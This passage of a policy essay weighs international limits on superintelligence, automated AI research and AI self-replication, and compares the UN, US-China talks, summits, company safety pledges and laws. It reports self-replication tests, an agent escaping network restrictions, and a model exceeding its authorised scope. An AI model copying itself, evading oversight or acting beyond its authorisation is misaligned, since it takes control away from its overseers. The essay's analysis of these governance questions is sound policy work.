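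The broadest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among its first supporters.

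On 24 September 2026, AI Safety Connect, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society issued a statement on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI with little or no human direction. They asked governments to start negotiating thresholds.

These proposals overlap only partly. A company whose human researchers built a superintelligence themselves would break the Future of Life Institute's prohibition but not the Beijing rule. The Beijing rule would cover a fairly weak model that copied itself across rented servers without human approval, even though the model was far from superintelligence. The Beijing rule also allows self-improvement that people approve and assist, but it doesn't define how much they must do, so an engineer who starts an automated research programme and reads its weekly summary arguably meets the requirement.

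The superintelligence statement has a different gap. Nobody is responsible for declaring that a scientific consensus exists, so governments would have to appoint a body to do so, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby it.

### What AI systems can do now

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two openly published models from Meta and Alibaba to copy themselves. The models had tools for running commands on a computer that already held their files. One produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The models did not have to obtain the files or find a computer to run them on, which are the hard parts.

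The UK AI Security Institute included those parts in RepliBench, a set of tests published in April 2025. Models could rent cloud servers and copy files out of poorly secured systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. The institute concluded that the five models it tested were not yet a credible threat. Those models are now well over a year old, and their successors are much better at long tasks and at breaking into networks, so the results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

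The Fudan result complicates the Beijing rule because copying a file is easy, and models that anyone can download can already copy themselves on an undefended machine. If the rule forbids the ability alone, it forbids widely used products. Negotiators would need to specify the defences that a system must be unable to get past.

The main figures on AI's share of AI research come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision.

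*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports a finding by METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR found that as of October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster, which might explain the gain without any help from Claude.

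Automated research is common, but fully automated research isn't known to exist. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no system the companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. They also found that the companies do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of new models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. Without such reports, a government could not tell whether a company was near a limit.

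The essay on Hyperdimensional supports worldwide laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, but warns that campaigners may go further and treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. This is a fair warning about drafting, because programmers have used older models to write code for newer ones for years, and a rule that covered this would stop ordinary work at every AI company.

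### The argument for a universal body

Everyone would bear the risk of losing control of a very capable system. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting in September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bearing that risk gives countries that don't build such systems a strong claim to be heard and informed. It is a weaker reason to think they must all sign before a rule can work, because only the countries that build the systems can limit them directly.

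The better argument for universality is that if only two countries adopted a strict limit, a company might move its research elsewhere or a third country might catch up. Emmanuel Macron's remarks to the General Assembly in September strengthen this argument somewhat. He said that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that a race to build frontier models was under way and said that France intended to take part.

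Supporters of a UN role also appeal to legitimacy. In the same debate, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused a few technology companies of bypassing the UN and its panel. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council the next day that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A limit on superintelligence would strengthen this complaint, because it would restrict what poorer countries may develop before most of them have begun.

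### What the UN has

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026, it appointed the panel's 40 members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy.

Secretary-General António Guterres presented the panel's preliminary report with its co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, before the Geneva meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to a UN transcript. In September the panel published a thematic brief on AI safety and the risks of losing human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that the panel also described the attack on Hugging Face. The Global Call had wanted a brief on red lines that inspectors could verify, which would need different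 work.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Assembly had planned for it to end with a summary by the two co-chairs, which does not bind governments, and had scheduled another session for New York in 2027. According to Xinhua, Guterres was still asking states on 24 November to use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, ways to evaluate and verify risks, and safeguards. Governments had evidently not settled those questions in July.

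France convened the Security Council session on 23 September, during its presidency. The Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibility for international security. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "a global regulator" and told the other members to legislate for their own people.

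The company leaders who briefed the Council were more open to international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can control them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, along with systems that would let states assess frontier models. His example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which would burden his own company much less than a limit on automated research.

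Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission supported the joint statement that Finland and Norway launched two days earlier. The signatories say that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control. They want UN members to consider an institution that would, among other things, convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. States would therefore meet after a company had reached a threshold. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down or pause development, as enikos.gr's *AI* reports, citing Politico. President Stubb of Finland prefers a UN body, but he told Politico that the question should stay open so that some governments would not reject the idea just because of the UN connection.

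He clearly had Washington in mind. The statement would not cover frontier AI companies unless the United States and China endorsed it, even if every other government did.

### Washington and Beijing

Very few states would have to agree first to a limit on the most capable systems. The United States has most of the leading developers, and China has nearly all the rest. France has Mistral, and Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but neither France nor the United Kingdom has a company that could overtake the American and Chinese developers without much more computing power.

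The United States and China have so far chosen to discuss something more modest than such limits. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the next exchange under their September agreement was due by November. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading. Trump had told the General Assembly that week that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and the White House now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so a treaty banning superintelligence in that sense would also ban ordinary chatbots.

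On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

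At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent's understanding about humans in military decisions came out afterwards in a television interview. None of these commitments mentions replication, automated research or a limit on training.

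Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Any limit on superintelligence would probably rely on tracking the same chips. If China sees American chip controls as an attempt to harm its industry, it will be suspicious of a treaty that requires it to declare where its chips are. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

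The incident channel could still help with replication. A government that learns that a company's system has copied itself onto foreign servers needs to reach the other government quickly and be believed when it says the intrusion was an accident. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, seven weeks before they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests. Both agreements followed from the Cuban missile crisis, and the hotline did not cause the treaty.

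### A treaty designed around two countries

The most detailed design for a superintelligence ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Its researchers published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states, and members would halt progress towards superintelligence while keeping the AI they already had.

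The draft mainly limits computation. Members would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would monitor runs above 10²². The cap is a hundredth of the threshold in the abandoned American control on exporting model weights. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to declare the chips and keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor.

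An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations, and several years at realistic efficiency. Breaking the treaty with a secret cluster just under the declaration limit would therefore be very slow.

Members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes training much more efficient. This is the most intrusive part of the draft, because it would put some mathematics and computer science off limits even to people who never use large computers. But without it, a limit on computation would weaken. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. AI systems that are good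 at research might speed this up.

Non-members would face trade restrictions and be cut off from chips. As a last resort, the draft would allow members to sabotage or attack a project they believed was heading for superintelligence. The United States and China could conceivably enforce such a rule against almost anyone else, but using force against each other would risk the kind of war to which the treaty is supposed to be a safer alternative.

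MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that AI progress could make the draft less effective. The second concern becomes more important each month because members would keep models already capable of useful research.

### What inspectors could observe

Chips are the easiest thing to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner claims. Such a register would be weakest for chips sold before it began, smuggled chips, and chips made in China, which outsiders could count only if Beijing let them in.

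The largest data centres are hard to hide. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 12,000 H100s for a hundred days at full speed, and perhaps three times as many in practice. Such a cluster draws tens of megawatts, about as much as a small town, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A developer could split the work among several smaller sites, though training would take longer.

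**Training runs** are harder to recognise, because the same building can train a model one week and serve customers the next. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that each chip occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would later check records from a sample of chips against the developer's account of its training, repeating some of the calculations. A developer could not easily invent a false training history that reproduced the recorded weights. The method requires changes to chips or their software, and inspectors would have to handle commercial secrets. It also depends on outside access to training processes, which Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept.

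**Automated research** leaves the fewest outward signs, because experiments directed by an AI look the same from outside as experiments directed by people. Inspectors would need to see a company's internal records and question its staff, and even then the company could put a person's name on each project. Sarma and colleagues' three measures would be a reasonable start for a reporting duty, but a hard limit on any one of them, such as the share of work that AI leads, would encourage companies to reclassify their work.

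### Why replication is harder to find

Counting chips would do little to enforce a ban on replication. A capable model's files fit on a portable drive, and many of the strongest open models can run on a single server with eight recent chips, which is below MIRI's limit for declaring hardware. An unauthorised copy that pays its bills would look like any other customer to a cloud company.

In an earlier statement, Chinese and Western scientists called for red lines that would require the immediate termination of an offending system, "including all copies", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Complying would require knowing where all the copies were. A company can shut down the copies on its own servers, but it could not find copies of a model whose weights it had published, or copies that had escaped and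 were hidden on other people's machines.

Governments would have a better chance of success before copies spread. Developers could test each model's ability to get past realistic defences, and protect the weights from theft by people and by their own AI agents. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research inside companies already have employee-like access to the most sensitive code and models. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, one of the steps that stopped models in the British tests.

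The tests and the security of the weights depend on the few states with frontier developers. Identity checks are needed in the dozens of countries where anyone rents out powerful servers, and a country that skipped them would become a refuge for self-replicating AI. Of the limits in this group, the one on replication therefore has the strongest case for being universal.

### Adopting a rule everywhere and enforcing it everywhere

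The argument for universal bodies conflates universal adoption with universal enforcement. A rule is universally adopted if every government accepts it and puts it into national law, and universally enforced if somebody can detect and stop a breach anywhere. The UN can provide something close to universal adoption, but enforcement may not follow. Resolution 1540, for example, binds every state but has no inspectors.

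| Limit | Who could cross it soon | What outsiders could see | Whose agreement comes first | Why wider adoption would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A few companies with very large data centres | Chips, power use, large training runs | United States and China | Stops development moving elsewhere |
| Fully automated self-improvement | The same companies | Little without access to records and staff | United States and China | Matters more as research needs less computing power |
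| Self-replication | Developers, then anyone holding a capable model | Very little once a copy has left | States with frontier developers | Needed almost at once, for identity checks and finding copies |

Limits on superintelligence don't need a universal body, at least for the next few years. A rule that binds the two leading powers and controls the supply of chips would cover nearly all the danger, and the other 191 UN members could cover very little of it without them. The case for a universal body gets stronger as training gets cheaper, and a bilateral deal would be badly out of date by the time a dozen more countries could train a superintelligence.

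Enforcement between the two powers might work better than critics of such treaties expect. If either broke a training limit, the other could credibly threaten to resume its own training. But each side would have to notice a breach early, since resuming would be useless if the other had already won the race.

A core agreement that others may join would use both kinds of forum. The nearest model is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. After years of unsuccessful talks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks, and they opened it to every other state three days after signing. More than 100 joined. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The world could tolerate some fallout from a few outsiders, but it might not be able to tolerate even one that built an uncontrollable superintelligence,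 so an AI treaty would need to put more pressure on states that stayed out. Control over chips provides some of that pressure.

Countries outside the core group could reasonably object that a uniform limit on training would leave the United States and China with the strongest models already built, and everyone else permanently behind. The core members could partly answer this by offering others access to those models and a vote on when to raise the limit. Payments to developing countries helped make the Montreal Protocol nearly universal, and Finland and Norway have already asked in their statement that stronger oversight not widen the gap between countries.

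Taiwan is another reason not to start in a UN body. It makes most of the chips that a limit on training would have to track, but it is not a UN member, and China would not let it sign a treaty as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced the same problem and has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades under a special arrangement that involves the United States. China would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for chip factories, and that is easier to achieve in a private negotiation than in the General Assembly.

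Limits on self-replicating AI could start with the General Assembly recommending that every country require large cloud companies to verify who rents their most powerful servers. Meanwhile, the states with frontier developers could agree on the tests a model must pass. The recommendation would not be binding, but it would not require an international regulator, and in 2024 the United States itself proposed requiring its cloud companies to verify their foreign customers.

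## What do AI summits and company pledges add?

Tests of whether a model can copy itself or help a beginner make a virus happen mostly inside the companies that build the models. Since 2023, international AI summits have brought these companies together with governments. In Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The pledge encouraged companies to look for dangerous abilities and publish what they would do if they found any. But it is voluntary, and by 2026 one of the most safety-minded signatories had weakened its own version of the pledge to avoid falling behind its rivals.

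### The summits from Bletchley to Geneva

| Summit | Governments that signed | Notable governments that did not | Promise on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, which Britain did not invite | To study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China, which attended | To develop shared thresholds |
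| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom | No leading AI power | Nothing specific |

At Bletchley, governments agreed for the first time that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group, without China, agreed with several companies that governments should help test new models.

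The ministers in Seoul came closest to what the Global Call wants. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by "autonomous replication and adaptation". They planned to work with companies and researchers to prepare proposals for shared thresholds before the next summit. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* described this as a plan for red lines.

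The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. The French hosts focused on investment and AI in the public interest, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

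Both governments returned to sign the New Delhi declaration, probably because it imposed no obligations on them. The text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) describes voluntary platforms for sharing AI resources and recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. It does not mention weapons, loss of control or thresholds. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made separate commitments there, but DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that these concerned data on AI's economic effects and testing models in more languages. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

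The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the Swiss government has dropped a meeting of heads of state to save money. Ministers could still adopt a rule, as they did with the Seoul statement, but a promise that restricts a country's largest companies usually needs the support of that country's leader. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

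### How the Seoul pledge works

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the French company Mistral. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign. More organisations joined by February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out a procedure that each company carries out for itself:

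1. The company decides at what point a model's risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. It explains how it chose this threshold and gives examples.
2. It publishes a safety framework that sets out the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. The deadline was the Paris summit.
3. It tests its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and keeps track of how close they are to a threshold.
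4. It applies safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and protection of the model's weights against theft.
5. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at enabling a beginner to make a dangerous virus, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company has not yet broken its pledge. It can add filters, estimate how many users would get past them, and release the model if it finds that number acceptable. The pledge therefore limits the risk that remains after safeguards. A red line on the ability itself would forbid the model however good the filters were. The difference matters most if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the company's filters.

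The pledge also covers fewer models than it seems to. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer whose model is eight months behind the leaders could argue that the pledge does not apply, even if the model is as dangerous as the leaders' models were eight months earlier. The definition excludes specialised biological design tools.

The companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with international agreements to which their home governments are party, a clause that could become useful to diplomats. For example, if the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention declared that helping individuals counts as assistance, the companies would already have promised to take that into account.

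Not every company met the deadline. In March 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, and Zhipu was not among them. In December 2024, 17 companies in China had made safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Those commitments included testing and transparency, but not a promise to stop.

### Three definitions of one threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help relatively unskilled people make biological or chemical weapons. The table paraphrases OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025, and the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

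| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What it helps them do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Make or obtain such weapons, and use them | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
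| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | No fixed date | The company's own reference scenarios |

A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another. A model that helped a small group of trained chemists with a modest budget might concern Google DeepMind but would not count as helping a novice. A model that taught beginners to grow a known virus, but not to spread it, might cross OpenAI's threshold before Anthropic's.

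OpenAI's fixed date lets it detect danger that builds up gradually, which the others may miss. Suppose that a beginner's chance of making a weapon was 1% with the tools of 2021, and that each new generation of models multiplied it by 1.3. After five generations the chance would be about 3.7%, but a company that compared each model only with the one before it would find a modest change every time and might never reach its threshold. The disadvantage of a fixed date is that a model can cross the threshold without adding any danger, if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

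The companies differ more widely on AI that speeds up AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for its highest level, called Critical, is whether AI achieves a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has a threshold at roughly twice the rate of progress between 2020 and 2024. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would cross Google DeepMind's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

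The governments in Seoul had promised to reduce the differences between companies' thresholds by agreeing on common ones themselves. Without a common threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether two companies mean the same thing when each says it is below the line.

### What the pledges changed

There is fairly good evidence that frameworks have changed company behaviour with moderate drawbacks. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and filters to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its weapons threshold. OpenAI took similar steps with its ChatGPT agent that July. No law required these steps, no attack had prompted them, and the filters inevitably blocked some legitimate scientists, so the companies' own rules are the most plausible explanation.

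The evidence from 2026, when stopping would have cost more, is less encouraging.

| Decision in 2026 | Relevant pledge | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause (February) | To stop if safeguards were not ready | Competition |
| OpenAI stops internal work on its Astra model that lacks stronger controls (August) | Stronger controls at the Critical level for hacking | The pledge, at least partly |
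| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (August) | None that clearly required it | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI pauses most work with tools on its most capable models (September) | None that clearly required it | An agent's escape from network restrictions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | None that clearly required it | Poor test results and probably commercial risk |

Anthropic's pledge is the clearest failure. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any company in a close race could make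 it, and a close race is when a promise to stop is most needed.

Whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments is debatable, and nobody has the authority to decide. The companies reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic published its new policy. But they also promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below the threshold, and the commitments make no exception for when a rival is close behind.

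OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first says so publicly and judges that this would not greatly increase the overall risk. An international agreement could remove the grounds for such exceptions, since a company whose rivals must also stop has less to lose by stopping.

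OpenAI's August decisions had different causes. On 7 August, according to Reuters, the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level for hacking, and it paused internal work that did not meet strengthened controls. Its framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the pledge probably contributed, although the Hugging Face attack three weeks earlier must have made everyone more cautious. OpenAI announced the two-week pause in training on 18 August. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connected the announcement with the attack, and the decision to rewrite the rules suggests that OpenAI had not anticipated such an attack when it wrote the old ones.

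The September decisions had even less to do with published thresholds. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The April 2025 framework sets thresholds for weapons, hacking and self-improvement, but none for disobedience. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, because one that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell to businesses. The framework may still have mattered indirectly by giving the company staff and procedures for testing models before release. Outsiders cannot measure that effect, and know about these decisions mainly from what the company and its employees have said.

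On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding. The external auditor is an improvement on Seoul, where companies promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But none of the reported terms names an ability that models must not have, so an auditor would presumably check each company against rules that the company chose. The summer's incidents and the pressure that followed are a more likely cause of the accord than the Seoul pledge.

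### How a pledge becomes law

Legislators can turn a pledge into law by requiring companies to have a framework and penalising those that break it. The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice on how to comply, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

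The code's safety chapter resembles the Seoul procedure. A company that signs it must define risk levels, test its models against them, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three are also among the Global Call's main concerns. The company still makes the initial judgement, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

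Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Because the Act covers any model that a company offers in the EU, it applies to American and Chinese developers, although a company could avoid it by keeping a model off the European market or using it only internally.

California took a lighter approach in SB 53, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Companies may change their frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification, so the law did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise a few weeks after it took effect.

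The California law therefore makes pledges more reliable only while they last. It also gives companies a reason to write vague ones, because a company that promises less is less likely to break its word. The European system reduces this problem, since the Commission can find a framework inadequate even if the company follows it exactly.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a prohibition much like a red line. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's that dropped the prohibition. The law takes effect in January 2027. The Trump administration has tried to override state laws on AI, so their future is uncertain.

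The pledges probably made these laws easier to pass. Several companies already had frameworks, so they could hardly argue that writing one was impossible, and Anthropic supported the California bill. The governments in Seoul did not need a treaty for this. However, this approach spreads only where legislators choose to copy it, and no equivalent law covers the whole United States or requires Chinese companies to stop at a threshold.

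### The G7 and the G20

The G7 and G20 are regular meetings of leaders, without a treaty or an inspectorate. In October 2023 the members of the G7, seven rich democracies and the EU, issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under what they called the Hiroshima process. Under the accompanying principles, organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety. This resembles a general prohibition, but it sets no threshold and compliance is voluntary. The leaders in Seoul built on the code, according to their declaration as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

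The G7 can agree faster than the UN because it has few members with similar legal systems, but it excludes China. The G20 includes China, the United States, Russia, India and the EU, and is the smallest established leaders' forum with both leading AI powers. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had proposed using it to broker a global AI agreement in September, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave a parliamentary committee more detail. The official English account, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, calls the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact" and lists four guardrails:

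- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham was responding to a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute judged that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also said it was highly uncertain whether AI would advance faster than people's ability to control it.

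The guardrails are not yet red lines, because they do not state what a government must do about a model that fails them. The first comes closest, and negotiators could turn it into one by banning the release of any model that its developer cannot reliably stop. The middle two would mainly strengthen the existing pledges by adding incident reports and outside checks. These are probably easier to agree on, since the American companies have already accepted an external auditor and the US and Chinese governments have discussed sharing practices for testing models.

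The main obstacle is getting American consent. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British government is considering something like a coalition of the willing, according to a Politico analysis of 4 December relayed by enikos.gr. Few people know what form the compact would take, and Burnham is likely to avoid any substantive step when he receives the presidency in Miami. A coalition without the United States and China would have the same weakness as the statement that Finland and Norway launched in September.

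The timetable is slow too. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham has admitted that the world cannot wait until then to act. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government is nonetheless putting international agreement ahead of its own AI legislation. Britain could ask other governments for binding tests more convincingly if it already required them by law of Google DeepMind in London.

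Politico cites Gordon Brown's chairing of the G20 during the financial crisis as a precedent. At the 2009 London summit, the leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which brings regulators together to agree on standards for banks. The board cannot fine anyone, but its members promise to put the standards into national law and then review one another's progress. A similar arrangement for AI could start with the testing standards that the AI Security Institute planned to publish before the Miami summit. But bank regulators in 2009 already had legal powers over banks, whereas few governments can yet order an AI company to withhold a model.

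### Rules that only developers can measure

Summits and pledges are best suited to red lines on how models behave. A model's ability to copy itself, evade oversight, resist shutdown or help create a virus may not show until someone tests for it. The developer can test earliest, because it has the training records and the model without safeguards. A rule drafted without developers would probably measure the wrong thing. Limits on computation, for example, can miss a small but dangerous biological model. Thresholds also need frequent revision, and a summit or company can revise them more easily than the parties to a treaty can.

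Summits and company pledges are much less suitable for red lines on how AI is used. AI companies do not decide whether a government delegates nuclear launch decisions to AI or uses it to watch its citizens, and they have limited power to refuse such uses. In February 2026 Anthropic declined to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

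Even when a red line concerns an AI system's behaviour, developers have a strong interest in the result of their own tests. Governments can reduce this conflict of interest if they choose the threshold, have an independent body repeat the most important tests, and require developers to stop when a model fails. Few governments have the staff to do this. The Associated Press puts the budget of the American centre for AI standards at about $10 million a year, an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The G20 could begin with a single behaviour, such as autonomous replication, which ministers from 27 countries have already recognised as a severe risk in the Seoul statement. Britain would then need to persuade China, which did not sign that statement, and the present American administration, which did not negotiate it.

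## What happens when several forums deal with the same AI risk?

Two weapons treaties, the Australia Group, Resolution 1540, the Seoul pledges and the EU's AI Act all bear on AI help with weapons. Their members and wording differ, and of the bodies behind them, only the Security Council can overrule the others. Political scientists call overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue without a hierarchy a "regime complex". These scholars disagree about whether overlap gives cooperation more chances to succeed or gives powerful governments more ways to avoid it.

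### Who owns a seed?

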